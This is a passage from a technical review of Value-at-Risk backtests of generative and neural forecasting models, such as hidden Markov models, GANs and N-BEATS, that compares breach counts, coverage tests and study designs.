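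He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, tested neural networks that forecast monthly S&P 500 returns. Their score is proportional to the quantile score averaged over all levels. Forecasting a mixture of four normal distributions instead of a single one improved the score by about 2.4% on average, but made the one-month forecasts 5.3% worse in the 2008 financial crisis. He and Zhang attribute the worse result to the mixture's extra complexity in a period with few test windows. The tester should therefore also report scores by sub-period.

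A breach count avoids some of these difficulties. If one-day forecasts have conditional coverage, the number of breaches follows a binomial distribution under what Nolde and Ziegel call "essentially no assumptions" about the returns or the forecasting method. A regulator can therefore calculate exact cut-offs that apply to every bank. The Diebold–Mariano test relies on a large-sample approximation and an estimated variance, which are harder to defend when a bank disputes the result after one year of data. The test also needs a standard model that can value every bank's portfolio.

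A one-sided count also doesn't penalise excessive caution, but the quantile score does, so a bank could rank lower in a comparison because its VaR was too high. The random forecaster is less of a concern in this setting, because capital requirements rise with reported risk and no bank would want to report on 95% of days that it could lose its whole portfolio.

Losses exceeded HAR's 1% VaR more than twice as often as they should have, so a regulator has good reason to reject those forecasts as they stand. Dimitriadis and Puke object that counting breaches gives banks the wrong incentive, because HAR fails while historical simulation, which reacts slowly to a crisis, may be acceptable. But a bank could keep HAR and raise its VaR forecasts. According to the decomposition, the best linear adjustment would have improved HAR's score from 4.018 to 3.748, while historical simulation would have improved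 only to 5.037. Nolde and Ziegel recommend adding comparative backtests to the existing rules, which would keep the pass-fail count and give banks a reason to prefer the more informative model.

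## What backtests of recent generative models found

Alswaidan and colleagues used the same kind of model to produce both constant and daily updated VaR forecasts, so their backtest is the clearest recent test of how much current information helps. They fitted hidden Markov models once, to SPY returns from January 2014 to January 2024, and tested them on the 572 trading days up to 20 April 2026. The models differ in the number of regimes (3 or 18) and in the distribution of returns within each regime.

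### Constant and updated forecasts

For the constant forecasts, the researchers simulated 1,000 paths, pooled all the simulated days and used one quantile of the pool as the VaR for the whole test period. They did the same with a bootstrap, which draws past returns at random, and with a simulated GARCH process. This GARCH forecast does not react to new returns, so its results are weak evidence about GARCH as a bank would use it.

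The updated forecasts depend on the probability of each regime. Let w_t(k) be the probability of regime k on day t, given all returns up to day t − 1, and let F_k be the distribution function of returns in that regime. The 5% VaR is the number that solves

Σ w_t(k) F_k(−VaR_t) = 0.05.

After each trading day the model recalculates the weights, while the regimes themselves stay as they were in January 2024. No sampling is necessary.

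The table shows the results for the main versions. The independence statistic comes from Christoffersen's test and has a cut-off of 3.84. A correct forecast would average 28.6 breaches of the 5% VaR and 5.7 of the 1% VaR.

| Forecast | Breaches, 5% VaR | Independence, 5% VaR | Breaches, 1% VaR | Independence, 1% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | | | | |
| Bootstrap | 19 | 5.26 | 5 | 13.18 |
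| Simulated GARCH | 24 | 5.87 | 6 | 20.87 |
| Hidden Markov, normal, 18 regimes | 19 | 5.26 | 3 | 18.98 |
| **Updated daily** | | | | |
| Hidden Markov, normal, 18 regimes | 26 | 0.52 | 9 | 2.36 |
| Hidden Markov, normal, 3 regimes | 35 | 0.01 | 9 | 2.36 |
| Hidden Markov, Student-t, 18 regimes | 29 | 1.39 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Hidden Markov, Student-t, 3 regimes | 32 | 0.77 | 8 | 2.81 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 24 | 0.84 | 8 | 2.81 |
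| CAViaR | 25 | 0.67 | 6 | 3.97 |

All the constant forecasts pass the Kupiec test, including those from three other hidden Markov versions not shown in the table. But three of the six have only 19 breaches, the lowest number that passes for a 5% VaR over 572 days. The test period was calmer than the fitting period. The worst 5% of daily returns began at about −1.36% in the fitting period and −1.10% in the test period, so a VaR based on the fitting period was too high.

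All six constant forecasts fail the independence test. The test statistics imply that three of the 19 breaches of the bootstrap's 5% VaR came the day after another breach, whereas about 0.6 would be expected if breaches were independent. They also imply that the three breaches of the hidden Markov model's constant 1% VaR came on consecutive days. The test period includes April 2025, when banks' breaches also clustered.

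Three pairs of consecutive breaches are weak evidence of clustering, because with one pair fewer the bootstrap's statistic would fall to 2.08 and it would pass the independence test. The evidence is much stronger in the data used for fitting, where the independence statistics for the 5% VaR range from 45 to 56. In those data, 30 of the bootstrap's 126 breaches came directly after another breach, compared with about six if breaches were independent. This evidence of clustering is sound because fitting makes the breach rate look better than it should but cannot improve the timing of breaches of a constant VaR.

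Updating the regime probabilities every day removed most of this clustering. All four updated hidden Markov models passed the Kupiec, independence and joint tests at both VaR levels. In the 18-regime normal version, two of the 26 breaches of the 5% VaR came directly after another breach, compared with three for the constant VaR, so the improvement is smaller than the change from failing to passing suggests.

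Passing the joint test does not rule out milder clustering of breaches. In the fitting data, the probability of breaching the bootstrap's constant VaR was 24% the day after a breach and 4% after a day without one, a correlation of about 0.2 between breaches on consecutive days. The researchers' power simulations suggest that the joint test would usually detect clustering this strong in the 5% VaR, but would fail to detect clustering half as strong more than half the time. For the 1% VaR, it would fail to detect even the stronger clustering more than half the time.

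The hidden Markov models did not clearly beat the two simpler conditional methods, filtered historical simulation and CAViaR, which also passed every test of the 5% VaR. For the 1% VaR, Alswaidan and colleagues see an advantage for their three-regime normal version, because it was the only method not rejected among those they put through the dynamic quantile test. Its p-value was 0.06, against 0.04 for filtered historical simulation and 0.01 for CAViaR. With nine breaches or fewer, the gap between 0.06 and 0.04 means very little. Quantile scores would have been a better comparison, but the study does not report them for these forecasts.

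The study calculates returns from each day's volume-weighted average price, whereas most backtests use closing prices. If the market falls sharply at midday, part of the fall appears in that day's return and the rest in the next day's, so one shock can cause breaches on two consecutive days. This affects the constant and updated forecasts alike, but it makes the independence results harder to compare with those of other studies.

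### Crises and refitting

The main test period was fairly easy for these models because it contained few conditions that were absent from the previous ten years. The researchers therefore also ran a walk-forward backtest with six periods, in which they fitted each model on earlier data, tested it on the next period, then moved both periods forward in time.

The VaR forecasts passed the joint test in 19 of 24 cases, with four cases in each of six periods. Correct forecasts would fail in about one of the 24, though the four cases in each period share the same returns and so tend to fail together. The five failures were concentrated in the COVID crash of 2020 and the start of the interest-rate rises in 2022. Daily updating evidently isn't enough when the market behaves differently from every regime in the fitted model, because the update can only move probability towards the most volatile regime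 already in the model.

Alswaidan and colleagues point out that every generator they compared failed in those two periods. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether simulated returns had the same overall distribution as the real ones, so the failures do not show that a daily updated GARCH or CAViaR forecast would have failed a VaR backtest in the same periods.

Refitting had mixed effects. The researchers refitted the normal versions every 63 trading days, using the previous five years of data, and repeated the main backtest:

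| Version, 5% VaR | Breaches, fitted once | Breaches, refitted quarterly | Joint test after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 regimes | 35 | 29 | 0.20 |
| 18 regimes | 26 | 19 | 5.91 |

The three-regime version improved to almost exactly the expected number of breaches. The 18-regime version became too cautious and only just passed the joint test, which has a cut-off of 5.99. The shorter window may have suited the 18-regime version less well because it has 342 free parameters, compared with 12 for the three-regime version, and five years provide only 1,260 returns for estimating them.

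The three-regime model still failed in the COVID period with monthly or weekly refits, and the monthly refits also caused new failures in other periods.

Simulations of individual shares showed the same trade-off. With 18 regimes and a single fit, 8% of simulated paths for the drug company Eli Lilly passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against the later data. Refitting the model every quarter raised Lilly's pass rate to 84% but lowered Disney's from 96% to 48%. The researchers' explanation is that a five-year window picks up new conditions sooner but discards older data that were still useful.

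A model can also fail because the market becomes calmer than it was in the data used to fit the model. The researchers fitted the same kinds of model to SPY returns from 1994 to 2004 and compared the simulations with returns from 2004–2006, when large moves were rare. Only 3–5% of the simulated paths passed. These tests assess simulated returns rather than VaR forecasts, and the study's VaR backtests cover only SPY.

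### A poor GAN that passed the Kupiec test

The study also includes a small GAN based on QuantGAN, a network designed for financial returns. None of its 1,000 simulated paths passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against either the training data or the test period, and its returns had far too few extreme moves. Yet a constant VaR taken from its pooled samples had a breach rate of 3.3% at the 5% level and 1.0% at the 1% level, and passed the Kupiec test at both. At the 5% level, it had the same 19 breaches as the bootstrap.

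The two results are compatible because a VaR depends on a single quantile. The tester also calculated that quantile from all the simulated days pooled together, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was applied to each path separately.

This result does not show that QuantGAN itself is poor, because the researchers built a much smaller network than the original, left out its special treatment of heavy tails, and trained it for only 15 passes of 120 steps. They describe it as a negative control, a model they expected to do badly, and say it is not a verdict on the QuantGAN literature. They did not test the timing of its breaches.

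A model can also simulate realistic returns but forecast VaR poorly, so a paper that shows the returns are realistic has not shown that the forecasts are good. In the test period, 92% of the bootstrap's paths passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compared with 78% for the three-regime normal model. The bootstrap is the better generator by that measure, but its VaR can't respond to a change in volatility.

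### Training on the risk measure itself

Most generative models learn to imitate returns in general, so training puts little weight on the rare losses that determine VaR. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* instead trains a generator to produce accurate VaR and expected shortfall forecasts. It does this in four steps:

1. The generator receives the last five daily returns of nine American shares and produces 2,000 possible ten-day paths.
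2. A trading strategy turns each path into a profit or loss.
3. The program calculates the 5% VaR and expected shortfall of these results.
4. It compares both with the strategy's result on the real path, using a joint score like the one of Fissler and colleagues, and adjusts the generator to lower the score.

In the full method, a second network searches for the trading strategy on which the generator scores worst. This is meant to stop the generator from learning only the strategies used in training.

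The approach builds on Tail-GAN, which also trains on a score for VaR and expected shortfall. But Tail-GAN learns from a fixed set of strategies, and its output does not depend on current market conditions. The unconditional generator in the table below follows Tail-GAN's design.

The researchers used daily data from June 1984 to August 2025 and kept 10% for testing. The strategies follow trends or bet on their reversal. DCC-GARCH is a version of GARCH for several assets in which correlations also change over time. The direct regression predicts VaR and expected shortfall from the same five days of returns without generating paths.

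| Model | Breach rate, 5% VaR | Joint score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with a recurrent network (LSTM) | 6.6% | −3.929 |
| Generator with a simple encoder | 2.5% | −3.920 |
| Generator without an encoder | 2.1% | −3.922 |
| Unconditional generator | 1.2% | −3.765 |
| DCC-GARCH | 14.8% | −3.774 |
| Direct regression | 1.5% | −3.760 |

The LSTM generator, which reads the five days in order, has the breach rate closest to 5% and the best score. All three conditional generators score better than the baselines, so recent returns seem to help. But two of them have at most half as many breaches as they should, so giving a generator current information does not ensure the right breach rate.

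Models with similar scores can also differ widely in calibration. The unconditional generator's forecasts are far too cautious and DCC-GARCH's are far too lax, yet their scores differ by only 0.009. The scores of the three conditional generators are equally close, although one has three times the breach rate of another.

*Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* reports no coverage test, no sub-periods and no number of test scenarios. If the test data are the last tenth of the record, they cover about 1,040 trading days. If a new ten-day path starts every day, the paths overlap, and 1,040 forecasts contain about as much information as 190 independent ones. The standard error of a correct model's breach rate would then be about 1.6 percentage points, so neither 6.6% nor 2.1% would be clearly different from 5%. Combining several strategies would reduce this error somewhat. The 14.8% for DCC-GARCH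 would still be much too high to explain by chance.

The 14.8% breach rate is surprisingly high for a GARCH model. In the Wells Fargo comparison, GARCH-t had a breach rate of 3.4% for the 3-month rate, and errors in the shape of the distribution usually matter much less at the 5% level. The ten-day horizon, the trading strategies or the way the baseline was fitted may have caused the high rate. The generators also had an advantage because, unlike DCC-GARCH, they trained on the same score and the same kinds of strategy used to judge them.

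All the breach rates come from generators trained on fixed strategies. For the full method, which also searches for the worst-case strategy, only scores are available. On ordinary strategies, the LSTM generator scored about the same with and without the search (−3.921 and −3.929). On worst-case strategies, it scored −3.888 with the search and −3.558 without. The difference was much larger for the generator without an encoder, which scored −3.761 with the search and +1.233 without. The search therefore made the generators more robust, but there is no evidence on whether it improved their breach rates.

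### Monthly forecasts with few breaches

He and Zhang studied whether a forecasting network's main body, which processes past returns, matters more than its output head, the last layer, which turns the result into a forecast. They combined four bodies with three heads, which forecast a single number, a normal distribution and a mixture of four normal distributions, respectively. For VaR, they drew 500 samples from each forecast.

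The backtest used monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023. It covered VaR forecasts one month ahead in five periods of 128 months, with a new model trained for each period on all the earlier data. N-BEATS and TimesNet are two of the network bodies. The GARCH model in the table uses a mixture of four normal distributions for its shocks.

| Model | Breaches of the 5% VaR in 640 months | Breach rate | Periods that pass the Kupiec test |
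|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS with mixture | 41 | 6.4% | 5 of 5 |
| GARCH with mixture | 26 | 4.1% | 3 of 5 |
| TimesNet with mixture | 23 | 3.6% | 3 of 5 |
| TimesNet with single number | 17 | 2.7% | 3 of 5 |

A correct forecast would have 32 breaches in total and about six in each period. With so few, a model passes the Kupiec test for a period with 3 to 11 breaches, a breach rate of 2.3% to 8.6%. A model with a true breach probability of 10% would pass more than a third of the time.

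He and Zhang call N-BEATS with the mixture head the best risk model of the four because it passed in every period and at all three VaR levels they tested (5%, 2.5% and 1%). But its 41 breaches are about 1.5 times as likely under a true breach probability of 7.7% as under one of 5%. The model may well understate risk slightly in most periods and still pass in all of them.

GARCH with the mixture shows the reverse. Its overall breach rate would pass the Kupiec test easily (LR = 1.3), but it failed in two of the five periods. At least one of those failures must have come from too few breaches. If both had come from too many, with 12 or more breaches each, the other three periods would have had at most two breaches between them and would have failed as well. The study does not report breach counts by period, so we cannot tell whether the other failure came from too many breaches.

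The results for the 1% VaR are inconsistent. TimesNet with the mixture had a breach rate of 0.78%, or five breaches in 640 months, yet the study lists it as failing in two periods. Over 128 months, the Kupiec test rejects a 1% VaR only if there are at least five breaches, so two failures would require at least ten. The calculation may have counted periods with no breaches as failures. That would be a mistake, because a correct 1% VaR has no breaches in 128 months about 28% of the time. It would also weaken the claim that only N-BEATS passed everywhere.

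All four models passed the independence test in every period, and the researchers conclude that the breaches do not cluster. With six breaches in 128 months, however, a correct model would average only about 0.3 pairs of breaches in consecutive months, and a faulty model could easily have none as well. The researchers also trained networks on daily S&P 500 returns, which would have given more breaches per year, but they ran the VaR tests only on the monthly data.

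The ranking of the models depends on the measure. GARCH with the mixture was 12.9% better than the reference network on a score for the whole distribution one month ahead, while N-BEATS with the mixture was 6.4% better. But N-BEATS had the lowest forecast of expected shortfall, at 9.4% of the portfolio, compared with 14.0% for TimesNet with the mixture. The researchers count this in its favour because a bank would need less capital. However, they did not backtest the expected shortfall, and N-BEATS had the highest breach rate of the four models at every VaR level, so its forecast could be too low.

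The mixture head's benefit also depended on the VaR level. Averaged over the network bodies, its quantile score was 8.9% better than the single-number head's at the 5% level but 7.2% worse at the 1% level, so testing only the 5% VaR would not have shown the worse result.

### Models or test design?

The table compares these studies with the Wells Fargo backtest. The breach rates are for the 5% VaR, except in the Wells Fargo study, where they are for the 5% quantile of the 3-month interest rate.

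| Study and model | Conditional? | Breach rate | Results for sub-periods? | VaR levels | Better than the baselines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alswaidan and colleagues, constant VaR | No | 3.3–3.5% | No | 5%, 1% | No, much like the bootstrap |
| Alswaidan and colleagues, updated daily | Yes | 4.5–6.1% | Pass or fail in six periods | 5%, 1% | About equal at 5%, unclear at 1% |
| *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)*, LSTM | Yes | 6.6% | No | 5% | Yes, on breach rate and score |
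| He and Zhang, N-BEATS with mixture | Yes | 6.4% | Pass or fail in five periods | 5%, 2.5%, 1% | More passes than GARCH but a worse overall score |
| Ericson and colleagues, Wasserstein GAN | Yes | About 4.65% | Breach rates in two halves | 2.5%, 5%, 10% and the upper tail | No |

Some of the differences come from the forecasts. The clearest case is the effect of daily updates in the hidden Markov study, which tested the 18-regime normal model with and without them on the same days and with the same parameters. N-BEATS and TimesNet used the same mixture head, data and test periods, so the gap between 41 and 23 breaches must come from the networks or from chance in training. Only repeated training would separate those two causes, and the breach counts are consistent with a single trained model per period.

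Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. The breach rates for the three-regime hidden Markov model (6.1%), N-BEATS (6.4%) and the LSTM generator (6.6%) are close, but the first is for daily losses on an index fund in a calm period, the second for monthly losses over several decades and the third for ten-day losses from trading strategies. A bank could not use these rates to choose a model for its own portfolio.

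Baselines with the same name also differ between studies. GARCH had breach rates of 3.4%, 4.1%, 4.2% and 14.8% in the four studies. Its VaR never changed in the hidden Markov study, while in the monthly study it had a flexible shock distribution and produced the best one-month score. A model that beats GARCH can therefore have beaten either a weak baseline or a very strong one. The most useful baseline is a conditional one that the researchers update as often as their own model, such as the filtered historical simulation in the hidden Markov study. The generative model's advantage at the 5% level disappeared against that baseline.

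The breach rate also depends on the test period. In the hidden Markov study, the bootstrap's 5% VaR had a breach rate of 5.0% in the data used for fitting and 3.3% afterwards, because the market changed while the forecast stayed essentially the same.

The studies differ in how well they would reveal errors that cancel out across periods. Ericson and colleagues found the GAN's opposite errors because they reported breach rates for separate periods. The passes and failures in the hidden Markov and monthly studies show which periods had errors, but not their size or direction. The LSTM generator has only an overall breach rate of 6.6%, which could be an average of 2% in calm markets and 15% in turbulent ones.
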